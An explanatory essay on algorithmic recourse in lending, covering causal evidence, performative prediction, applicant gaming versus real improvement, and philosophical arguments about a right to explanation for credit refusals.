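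Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) analysed the same trial in more detail in *Credit building or credit crumbling?* They found that the effect depended most on how much participants had borrowed through instalment loans, which require fixed monthly payments. Six months after the start, they estimated a gain of 15 points for the third of participants with the least instalment borrowing and a loss of 17 points for the third with the most. The second group had fallen further behind on their payments, mostly on other loans. Another monthly bill seems to have been too much for them, even though they got most of the money back immediately.

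A lender could use these results without knowing how credit scores work. An applicant's file shows whether they have instalment loans, so the lender could suggest a credit-builder loan to applicants who have none and warn the others. It should be careful about advising people unlike those in the trial, who all belonged to one credit union, were already interested in the loan and mostly had household incomes below $30,000.

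A simpler comparison than the trial's could have badly misled the lender. Among people who had immediate access, scores improved by 11 points more for those who opened a loan than for those who didn't. Since access had no effect on average, Burke and colleagues conclude that people whose credit was already improving were more likely to take the loan. A lender that saw only the 11 points might have recommended the loan to everyone, including people in debt whom it would harm.

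Plečko and colleagues suggest that lenders also keep "recourse data", records of the same people before and after they act on advice. These would show how far a person's unobserved circumstances stay the same between applications, which a comparison of separate groups can't show. But their method assumes that the recorded features account for who follows the advice. The credit-builder trial gives a reason to doubt this, since people may act because their circumstances are improving in ways the lender can't see. A lender could reduce the problem by choosing at random who gets the advice and tracking both groups.

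### How much causal knowledge is enough?

Advice that leaves out causes assumes that when a person changes some features, the others will stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out that keeping the others the same can take effort, which such advice does not count. A lender that knows a few of the causal links between features should therefore usually give better advice by using them.

Sometimes an action works under every plausible causal graph. Li and colleagues simulated loan applicants for whom the data allowed four possible graphs. When applicants could increase their savings directly, the researchers found an action that passed under all four graphs for 94% of applicants, and about 99% of those actions worked under the true equations. When applicants could change their savings only indirectly, for example by earning more, they found such an action for 20%. With eight possible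 graphs, that share fell to 2%.

Relying on partial knowledge can make advice look much more reliable than it is. In another simulation, with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, Li and colleagues recommended an action if it passed under at least 80% of the graphs. They found such an action for 436 of 1,000 people. All 436 recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked under the equations that had produced the data. The rule allowed an action to fail under up to four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

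When the researchers required an action to pass under all 20 graphs, they made only 341 recommendations, but 251 of them worked. The stricter rule gave more people advice that worked and far fewer people advice that failed. About a quarter of the recommendations still failed, even though the simulation had no hidden common causes. A lender would mislead applicants if it told them such advice was certain to work, or if it presented the share of graphs under which the advice passed as their chance of success.

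Partial knowledge seems good enough for warnings about side effects, and for advice that leaves a wide margin under every plausible assumption. It is not enough to promise that a $6,700 raise will get the applicant a loan. But the applicant probably knows better than the lender how much of a raise they would save. The lender could explain that staying a year would leave the applicant ten points short, and that each extra $1,000 is worth one point as income and two as savings. The applicant could then work out the rest without the lender having to guess.

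## What happens when applicants follow the advice?

The applicant with 55 points can pass by staying at the same address for three more years. If time at an address has the same relationship to repayment as it did among the 1,000 borrowers, the applicant will be accepted without becoming more likely to repay.

One such applicant makes little difference to a lender, but many would change the data used to build its next score. Suppose the lender tells all the short-term residents among those borrowers that it would lend to them if they stayed at their current address. The result depends on which of them follow the advice.

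| Who stays put | Long residents who repay | Short residents who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 455 of 500 (91%) | 395 of 500 (79%) |
| 300 of the 400 in unsteady work | 680 of 800 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| All 400 in unsteady work | 755 of 900 (84%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Only the 100 in steady work | 550 of 600 (92%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

If all 400 people in unsteady work stay put and the lender keeps its old rule, it lends to 900 people instead of 500, and defaults rise from 45 to 145. People who moved recently now repay more often than long-term residents, because the only people still moving are in steady work. If the lender then retrains its model by fitting a logistic regression to the new data, the weight on long residence changes from about +1 to about −1.3, so people who stayed put for years to qualify for a loan would lose points for it.

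The advice can stop working long before that. Once 300 people have followed it, address no longer predicts repayment. But if only the 100 people in steady work stay put, address predicts repayment better than it did before. They were good borrowers whom the lender refused under the old rule, so following the advice helps both them and the lender, even though staying put hasn't made them more likely to repay.

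Researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction, because using the model changes the outcomes it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that this can happen even if applicants do nothing. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

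### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features to get a better decision. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that each person weighs a better score against the effort of getting it. Someone with record x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the model's score and c is the cost of the action. Much of the earlier work treated all such responses as manipulation. Miller and colleagues instead ask what the responses do to the real outcome, Y:

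improvement = E[Y after people respond] − E[Y before]

If this is positive, the decision rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule will produce better engineers. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will improve only an applicant's file. The company's past hiring data could look the same in both cases.

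Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without solving this causal problem. Suppose a procedure always finds such a rule if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. Suppose also that either savings directly affect debt or debt directly affects savings, but we don't know which. Debt is the outcome to improve, and people can change only their savings. If savings affect debt, the procedure will find a rule. If debt affects savings, changing savings does nothing to debt, so the procedure will report that there is no rule. Either result would show us the direction of cause and effect, which we generally can't learn from data on past borrowers.

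The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by acting on one of its causes. It also does not rule out experiments, such as the trial of credit-builder loans, which provide causal information missing from past data.

A lender doesn't have to drop every feature that isn't a cause of repayment, though. In another example by Miller and colleagues, a model uses only an effect of the outcome, but people still improve because changing a cause as well takes less effort than changing the effect alone. A payment record can work like this, because most people would find it easier to budget and pay their bills than to falsify the record.

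### Advice that aims at improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose recommending the cheapest action that would probably improve the real outcome:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(repay after a | x) ≥ p

The lender or applicant chooses p, the required chance of repayment. Under this rule, the lender wouldn't tell the applicant with 55 points to wait three years. It might recommend saving if it knew that saving helps people repay.

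König and colleagues argue that a lender can sensibly give only advice that makes applicants more likely to repay. If it promises to accept people who follow other advice, it has made a "binding commitment to misclassification." If it makes no promise, people may put in the effort and still be rejected by the next model. An accurate model should recognise real improvement even after retraining.

Improvement still doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the person's new record may not fully reflect it. If the lender approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is above t, the method guarantees that

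P(acceptance) ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t)

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, people who follow the advice have at least a 90% chance of acceptance. A lender is likely to be stricter. At t = 0.85, the guaranteed chance falls to 67%, and at t = 0.95 there is no guarantee, although the actual chance may be higher.

The guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are right on average for people who have acted on the advice. To meet this condition, a lender that knows the full structural causal model can build a special predictor that also considers the person's old record and the actions they took. If it knows only the causal graph, it can use an ordinary model, as long as that model is the best possible and there are no hidden common causes. Steady work is a hidden common cause in the borrower table, so the lender there couldn't rely on this guarantee.

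König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets for which they knew the true causes. In the three where gaming was easy, methods designed only to get people accepted improved almost nobody. In one, about programming skill, those methods recommended only polishing a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience. This took more effort, but other models trained on the same data would nearly always have accepted people who did it, while they often rejected people who had only polished their profiles.

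### Which advice survives retraining?

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues study what happens when the company retrains its model on people who followed its advice. They call advice performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone whose new record the old model would have accepted, however many such people are in the new data.

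Advice is valid if people with the same new record have the same likely outcome, whether or not they acted on the advice. The advice in the borrower table falls far short of this condition. Among the 900 long residents, the 500 who had always stayed put repay at 91%, and the 400 who followed the advice repay at 75%. Their records look the same to the lender, so the retrained model predicts an 84% chance of repayment for all of them.

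If there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways. The first is that people act on effects of the outcome. In the main example, a company tells rejected software engineers either to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub. The degree teaches them something, but GitHub activity is mostly an effect of skill, and tools can generate it automatically. If many applicants use these tools, activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model may no longer use it.

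König, Fokkema and colleagues derive how much the prediction changes in the simpler cases. Among people who have followed the advice, it becomes a weighted average of the old prediction and a prediction based on causes alone. The weight on the second is the share of people with that record who reached it by acting on an effect. Suppose a record used to indicate a 50% chance of being qualified, but a person's degree and experience alone would indicate 30%. If 40% of the people with that record inflated their GitHub activity, the new prediction is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%. A company that requires 50% would now reject everyone with that record, including those who hadn't inflated anything.

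The second way is subtler, because it can affect even people who change only things that cause them to be qualified. In another invented example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified. If they all get degrees, about 18% of them become qualified. They are still much less likely to be qualified than the earlier graduates, and the company can't tell the two groups apart. If the new graduates make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

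This doesn't happen if the hidden influences on the outcome take new random values before the second application, as the weather might, or under some common kinds of equation, including those that add up causes and hidden influences. In either case, advice to act only on causes stays valid.

The researchers then simulated retraining in six settings, with people who had followed advice making up a third of the new data. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change. In five settings, retraining cut acceptance by 79 to 98 percentage points among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal advice aimed at acceptance. One of these five used a causal model fitted to real data on college students. In the sixth setting, acceptance fell by 1 to 16 points. Acceptance didn't fall in any setting for people who had followed improvement-focused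 advice. These results show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easier than improving, but not how often lenders would give such advice.

### Lenders that keep retraining

After a lender retrains its model, applicants may respond to the new one, and the lender may have to retrain again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

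*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* examines when repeated retraining reaches such a point. The lender scores people by adding up weighted features, and everyone makes the change that best trades a higher score against effort:

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

Here w holds the lender's weights, C describes how hard each change is to make, and G describes how changing one feature affects the others. People respond more strongly when κ is larger. The formula doesn't include the person's own record, so everyone makes the same change, which is a large simplification. Each time the lender retrains, it uses both the changed records and the changed outcomes.

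The paper proves that retraining gets close to a stable model, given enough data and some technical conditions, if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

γ and β describe how the lender's measure of error curves and how sensitive it is to changes in the data. Λ grows when changes are cheaper or spread further through the causal graph. Roughly, the lender can catch up with its applicants if they don't respond too strongly.

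In the experiments, the proof covered only κ below about 0.00000001, so it offers little practical assurance. The simulation results were more encouraging. On data about credit card customers in Taiwan, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength of response tested. On simulated loan applications, it failed to settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15, but a more gradual procedure still made steady progress. On both datasets, the stable model made smaller errors than a model that ignored people's responses, and the gap widened as people responded more strongly.

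The Taiwan results are limited evidence about real borrowers. Nobody had observed what happened after customers changed their features, so the outcome was a probability that another model generated from the same features. The researchers also used regression to estimate the effects of changes, so they could have mistaken a proxy for a cause. In their main setup, the feature treated as easiest for a customer to change was the credit limit, which the lender sets.

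### Better applicants and more mistakes

Advice can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when everyone who follows it becomes more likely to repay. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) explain in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this happens when advice moves applicants to the pass mark, where their outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose ten applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. A lender that refuses them all makes one mistake on average. If advice raises each applicant's chance to a pass mark of 50%, the lender approves all ten and makes five mistakes on average.

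Offering advice provably raises the error rate whenever the model is the best possible, the pass mark is a 50% chance of a good outcome, and the advice takes people only as far as that mark. In a simulated example, offering advice to everyone refused raised the error rate from about 10% to 31%, even though people improved as much as their new records suggested. If nobody had improved, the error rate would have reached 50%.

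The result is less worrying for ordinary lending than it sounds. It gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one, but lenders usually lose much more from a default, so they refuse many people who would probably repay, such as the short residents in the borrower table, 79% of whom repay. By this measure, most of those refusals are already mistakes, and approving the same people after they improve would reduce the total number of mistakes.

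Tests on real datasets, which again used a model to simulate outcomes after the advice, also gave mixed results. On census data, counterfactual advice raised the error rate of logistic regression from 21% to 30% but lowered that of a boosted-tree model from 15% to 5%. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where only 7% of people had the bad outcome, advice seemed to reduce errors for several models, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure.

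Fokkema and colleagues also show that a lender may respond to applicants following the advice by moving its pass mark. If people just below 70 points can all gain 15 points without becoming more likely to repay, the lender can raise the mark to 85. The same people then get loans as before, but those who would have passed with 70 points must now do extra work. If the extra points do reflect a better chance of repayment, the lender again approves the same people, but fewer of them default.

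### Do detailed reasons invite gaming?

Lenders often argue that if they explain their decisions in detail, people will game the system. The best evidence for this is an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers built a phone app like those used for digital credit, which score people by how they use their phones. The app offered participants money if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned the rule it used to guess, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

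That is a substantial loss, but participants had a clear incentive to imitate someone else and learned details that a US notice wouldn't reveal. The researchers also built models that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to manipulate. Text messages, for instance, were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications were easier than incoming ones. They estimated that switching from a secret standard model to a fully disclosed model of this kind would reduce performance by only about 8%.

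A common reply to lenders is that people can game a model only if it relies on features that don't cause the outcome. On this view, a lender that scored people on income and savings could publish its whole formula, because anyone who raised their score would also become a better borrower.

But people can also lie about things that affect repayment, such as income. The applicant with 55 points could claim to earn $55,000 instead of $40,000 and would immediately have 70 points, but would be no more able to repay. Björkegren and colleagues cite a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

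Even an accurate figure can rise without the applicant's finances improving, for example if their brother lends them $7,500 for a week. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it can be meaningless to label a feature as causal or non-causal, because some ways of changing it affect the outcome and others don't. It makes more sense to classify the applicant's actions, counting saving as improvement and borrowing to look richer as gaming.

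The reply also overstates the danger of features that aren't causes. Applicants can't change their age, and it is hard to fake twenty years at an address if the lender checks official records. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) suggests asking how closely a feature tracks what the decision maker cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether their changes would lead to wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is possible in only a narrow range of cases. They also point out that people can rarely falsify the data directly, which is probably true of a credit bureau's records but less so of stated income that nobody verifies.

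Even where gaming is a risk, a lender can tell applicants which way to change an easily altered feature without revealing its exact weight. It can also check the facts it relies on. Payslips would expose the false income, and six months of bank statements would show that the brother's $7,500 had arrived the week before.

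## Is an actionable explanation what people are owed?

Suppose the lender tells the applicant with 55 points that another $7,500 in savings would get them the loan, and promises to honor that offer for three years. The lender doesn't mention length of residence, which lost the applicant more points than anything else. The applicant now knows what to do, but not the main reason for the refusal.

Some researchers think advice on what to change is the best explanation a lender can give. Others think lenders owe applicants the actual reason, a justification for using it, or the means to challenge the decision. Some philosophers doubt there is any general right to an explanation.

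### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2021) bases this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy," the ability to stand up for themselves when dealing with powerful institutions. To do this, people need some say in the rules, enough knowledge of the rules to plan around them, and a way to hold decision makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness.

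Planning depends partly on accountability. An applicant has little reason to save for two years to meet a lender's requirements if an error they have no way to find in their file could cause another refusal.

Vredenburgh's main example comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model to help identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its developer kept the details secret, so teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. They needed to know whether the score was right, and advice on getting a better one next year would have been little use to them.

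The argument applies to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and in which some people have authority over others. It also requires that explanations protect self-advocacy better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh proposes a right to explanations of the rules, including their justification, and of what causes outcomes across the population, with free expert help. An expert might tell the applicant with 55 points that each year at the same address is worth five points, and explain how the lender justifies counting it. The advice to save $7,500 would help the applicant plan but would not contribute to accountability.

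### The applicant near retirement

People who favour advice also argue that it helps people plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, two of its main defenders, argue that people need to know how to reverse decisions because their long-term plans depend on those decisions. Someone who can't get a car loan may also be unable to take a job across town.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, call this the "recourse-first" view and reject it. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. A bank that put recourse first would mention only the debt and income, because the applicant can't change their age.

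The applicant might then spend years paying off debt without learning that age was the main obstacle. They would also be older when they reapplied, so the bank might require them to have even less debt.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also worry that advice shifts responsibility from the institution to the person. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could act on this explanation next time, but it would hide that the landlord was at fault.

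Their alternative puts understanding first. The bank would always have to explain the core reasons for its decision, and could add advice as long as it called it a recommendation. They also want companies to register their methods in advance, so that companies can't pick a convenient explanation from thousands of true ones.

This would help the 65-year-old, but it assumes that decisions have identifiable core reasons. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for finding them. The feature that counted most can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with and how it divides joint effects between features. So a lender that must give the core reason has some freedom to choose it, though it would struggle to leave out age if age came first in every reasonable comparison.

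Huang and Grote point out that even giving the true main reason for a decision can hide discrimination. Suppose race played a small part in a refusal, but the applicant would have been accepted if their race alone had been different. That should be enough to challenge the decision, even if income mattered more.

### Evidence for a challenge

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from getting a better one in future. To contest a refusal, a person needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. That evidence often concerns race, sex, age or another trait people can't easily change, so a single counterfactual explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

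Even a relevant explanation may not be enough to challenge a decision. Employers that used a personality test turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs. If he had learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that he worked well, but another applicant with the same test result might not have such reports.

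The number of explanations needed can also grow quickly. An employer's model might reject a black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have got an interview as a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes three tests for two yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debt as too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already is. If it tells her only that a larger deposit would have been enough, she won't find the mistake. For simple mistakes like this, an easier solution is for the bank to ask her to check her record.

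Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model, with case workers to help them choose what to ask. A case worker might have seen the connection between Behm's illness and the test before he did. Providing case workers would cost much more than sending an automatic notice, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical of standard explanations. Suppose LIME suggests that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved an applicant's chances. They prove that an implausible explanation like this shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar record. The model may still be right about this applicant.

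They look instead for evidence that should change a lender's decision by the lender's own standards. The clearest case is evidence that the data was incorrect. Another is relevant information the model didn't use, such as the drafts a student could produce to answer an accusation of cheating.

Freiesleben and colleagues' most original proposal is that lenders should disclose when equally well-supported models disagree about an applicant. Such models may differ only because of arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training. If 40 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 60 would refuse, at least 40 are wrong about that person, whichever decision is right.

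Disagreement is a good reason to review an application again, but not to approve it automatically. It will be common among applicants near the pass mark, and a lender that approved them all would in effect lower the mark.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to the lender's standards, which is the larger gap. Suppose a lender marks people down for living in a postcode where many borrowers default, and most residents belong to one ethnic group. The record may be correct and all the models may agree. An applicant could still object to the use of postcodes, but only if they knew about it. "Postcode" would be poor advice, since few people would move house to get a loan, but it might be the most important information on the notice.

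Contesting a decision helps only people whose refusal was wrong or unfair. An applicant the lender correctly judged unlikely to repay has little to gain from an appeal but may gain a lot from advice. Applicants can't tell whether they need an appeal or advice until they know why the lender refused them. This seems to be the best argument for requiring lenders to give the actual reason, even when nobody can act on it.

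### Explaining the model or justifying the refusal

Górski argues that even an accurate technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a consumer. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to state the facts and the law and show how they lead to the verdict, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired during the trial.

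Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a credit bureau's score, just as a judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert decided. The bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them to the refusal.

This would better answer the German consumer who asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A feature attribution could show how many points he lost because of his address, but he wanted to know why his address should count at all.

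Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail people is weaker than his argument. It comes largely from studies of lawyers, who were unsure how to interpret highlights marking the parts of a text that most influenced a model's output. Loan applicants looking at a short list of financial features have an easier task, though the interviews about Alex's credit card suggest that they also misread what they see.

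A justification, unlike some technical explanations, can also be convincing without describing how the decision was made. A lender whose model refused someone because of their profession could write a sensible paragraph about the applicant's income instead. The losing side in court can appeal and attack the judge's reasoning, but few refused applicants have the time or information to challenge a lender's. A duty to justify decisions would therefore work best alongside a duty to name the features the model actually used.

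Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by a layer of expert rules. The rules would have to check each justification against the scoring model as well as the law. Otherwise the applicant might get a well-argued defence of a decision the lender never made.

### Doubts about a right to explanation

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) objects that opaque models often can't supply the explanations that such a right would require. An applicant refused a mortgage might learn that their lack of long-term loan history made the difference. To judge whether the refusal was fair, they would also need to know why that lack counted against them, since it might indicate inexperience with credit or only that they aren't rich. Taylor thinks models don't have reasons for their decisions.

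She also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which features made a difference in the most complex models. This seems too pessimistic for credit scoring. Running the model again with one detail changed will show whether that change would have reversed the decision, though not which feature mattered most.

Explaining why a feature counts is harder, but the explanation doesn't have to come from the model. Somebody at the lender chose to collect addresses and approved a model that rewards long residence, and that person can be asked to defend the choice. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but replies that companies usually keep those reasons hidden. That is an argument for making companies disclose them, and it doesn't show that companies are unable to do so.

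When a model uses thousands of features, though, the only reason for using a particular one may be that it helped predict repayment. The honest explanation is then "people like you have defaulted more often." An applicant may find that inadequate, but they will know what they are objecting to.

Taylor also argues that a serious right to explanation would require institutions to be much more open than anyone ever asked bank managers to be. This is partly true of credit. US lenders have long had to give reasons, but they have never had to justify their criteria to each applicant.

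Taylor's alternative is to judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's model consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it works. Outcome data can show patterns that no single notice would reveal. But Aisha couldn't learn from it that the bank had her debts wrong. Taylor also concedes that it is unclear how well this approach would protect people's control over their own lives.

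Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices in science policy.

Rarity is a weaker objection when nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong. If one refusal in a hundred rests on a mistake that only the applicant would recognise, the lender has to explain all hundred to catch it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost. A short list of reasons costs little, but a case worker for everyone would cost a great deal, so the objection is much stronger against Huang and Grote's proposal than against an ordinary notice.

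### Who decides what would help?

To give useful advice, a lender has to judge what would be good for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. The explanation is meant to give applicants more control over their lives, but the lender first has to assume what they want and can do.

Suppose the applicant with 55 points is looking after an elderly parent and needs to spend their savings on care. Advice to save $7,500 is close to useless to them, while a higher-paid job might both get them approved and cover the care. The lender could give more useful advice if it knew about the parent, but the applicant may not want to tell it.

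People sometimes give up privacy and control to get better advice. Clients tell their lawyers private things and let them make some decisions, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy. But Barocas and colleagues point out that lawyers must act in their clients' interests, whereas lenders generally need not. A lender that knew about the parent could recommend a more suitable way to get the loan, or it could recommend a more expensive loan.

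A lender that tells an applicant what to change is making a judgment about how that person should live. Offering several options reduces this problem, because the applicant makes the final choice. Giving the actual reason for the decision avoids much of it. To say that length of residence counted most, the lender has to understand its own model and choose a fair comparison, but it doesn't have to choose what the applicant should change.

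Barocas and colleagues connect this to two ideas of respect. One is to give people information that helps them get what they want. The other is to tell them what counted against them because they deserve to know. Advice that leaves out race or age could help people get what they want without telling them what counted against them, and could mislead them into thinking that the decision had depended on things under their control.

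A bare reason can also do harm if people mistake it for advice. Suppose the applicant reads "length of residence," turns down the job in another city that pays $15,000 more a year, and stays for three years, giving up $45,000 before tax. If they save a quarter of any extra income, as in the earlier example, the new job would have got them the loan within about a year, even after paying to move. The reason was accurate and the lender never told them to stay, but they would have been better off with no notice, or with one explaining that the reason wasn't a plan for getting approved.

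Advice should therefore meet a stricter standard than a reason. A reason only has to be true of the decision already made, but advice should also be likely to work for someone who follows it. A lender that can't meet that standard does less harm by giving the reason and saying that it has no reliable advice.

### Limiting what lenders may use

Regulators could restrict the models instead of improving the explanations. They could allow only interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, or let models use only features that affect repayment.

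An interpretable model makes it easier to see which features counted, but it doesn't make those features more sensible. For example, SCHUFA's twelve criteria and published points are easy to follow, but one criterion is how long someone has lived at their address.

Using a simpler model may reduce accuracy only slightly. If a lender can produce many models that predict equally well, it can choose a simpler one without losing accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues note that researchers already commonly make this argument. According to research cited by Górski, banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, mostly because their own staff can work with them. But the simplest model isn't always among the most accurate, and a lender would have to test this on its own data.

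Restricting the features lenders can use is a larger change. European lenders already have to base their assessments on financial and economic circumstances, but a rule that allowed only *causes* of repayment would go much further and exclude most payment records, which predict repayment well. Lenders also often don't know which of their other features are causes.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue for using more information because, if a model makes the best possible use of its features, adding features can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. However, their proof works only if the pass mark is a 50% chance of repayment, and lenders normally require much more than that.

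In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, suppose the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If it knows nothing about individual borrowers, it estimates an 85% chance for everyone, approves all 1,000 and makes 150 mistakes. If it knows how long they have lived at their addresses, it approves only the 500 long-term residents. It then makes 45 mistakes by lending to people who default and 395 by refusing people who would have repaid.

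The lender still prefers to use addresses because it earns about 10% more. Extra information never makes such a lender worse off on average if it is free and the model uses it perfectly. But here, using addresses makes 395 good borrowers worse off.

Banning the use of addresses would help those borrowers only if the lender could afford to lend to everyone. The table compares this lender with one that requires a 90% chance of repayment because it loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

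| What the lender knows | Default costs 4 times as much | Default costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 500 loans, 45 defaults | 500 loans, 45 defaults |
| Nothing about individuals | 1,000 loans, 150 defaults | No loans |
| Whether work is steady | 500 loans, 25 defaults | 500 loans, 25 defaults |

A ban on using addresses would stop the stricter lender from lending at all. Real lenders have other information, so the effects would be less extreme, but the same ban could still expand credit at one lender and reduce it at another. People with little or no credit history might lose the most, since lenders often have only unusual data to judge them on.

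Replacing a proxy with a record of the cause works better in this example. A lender that knows who has steady work makes the same number of loans with fewer defaults, and the reason it gives has a real connection to repayment. But it refuses all 500 people in unsteady work, 375 of whom would have repaid, and few of them could get a steadier job to qualify for a loan.
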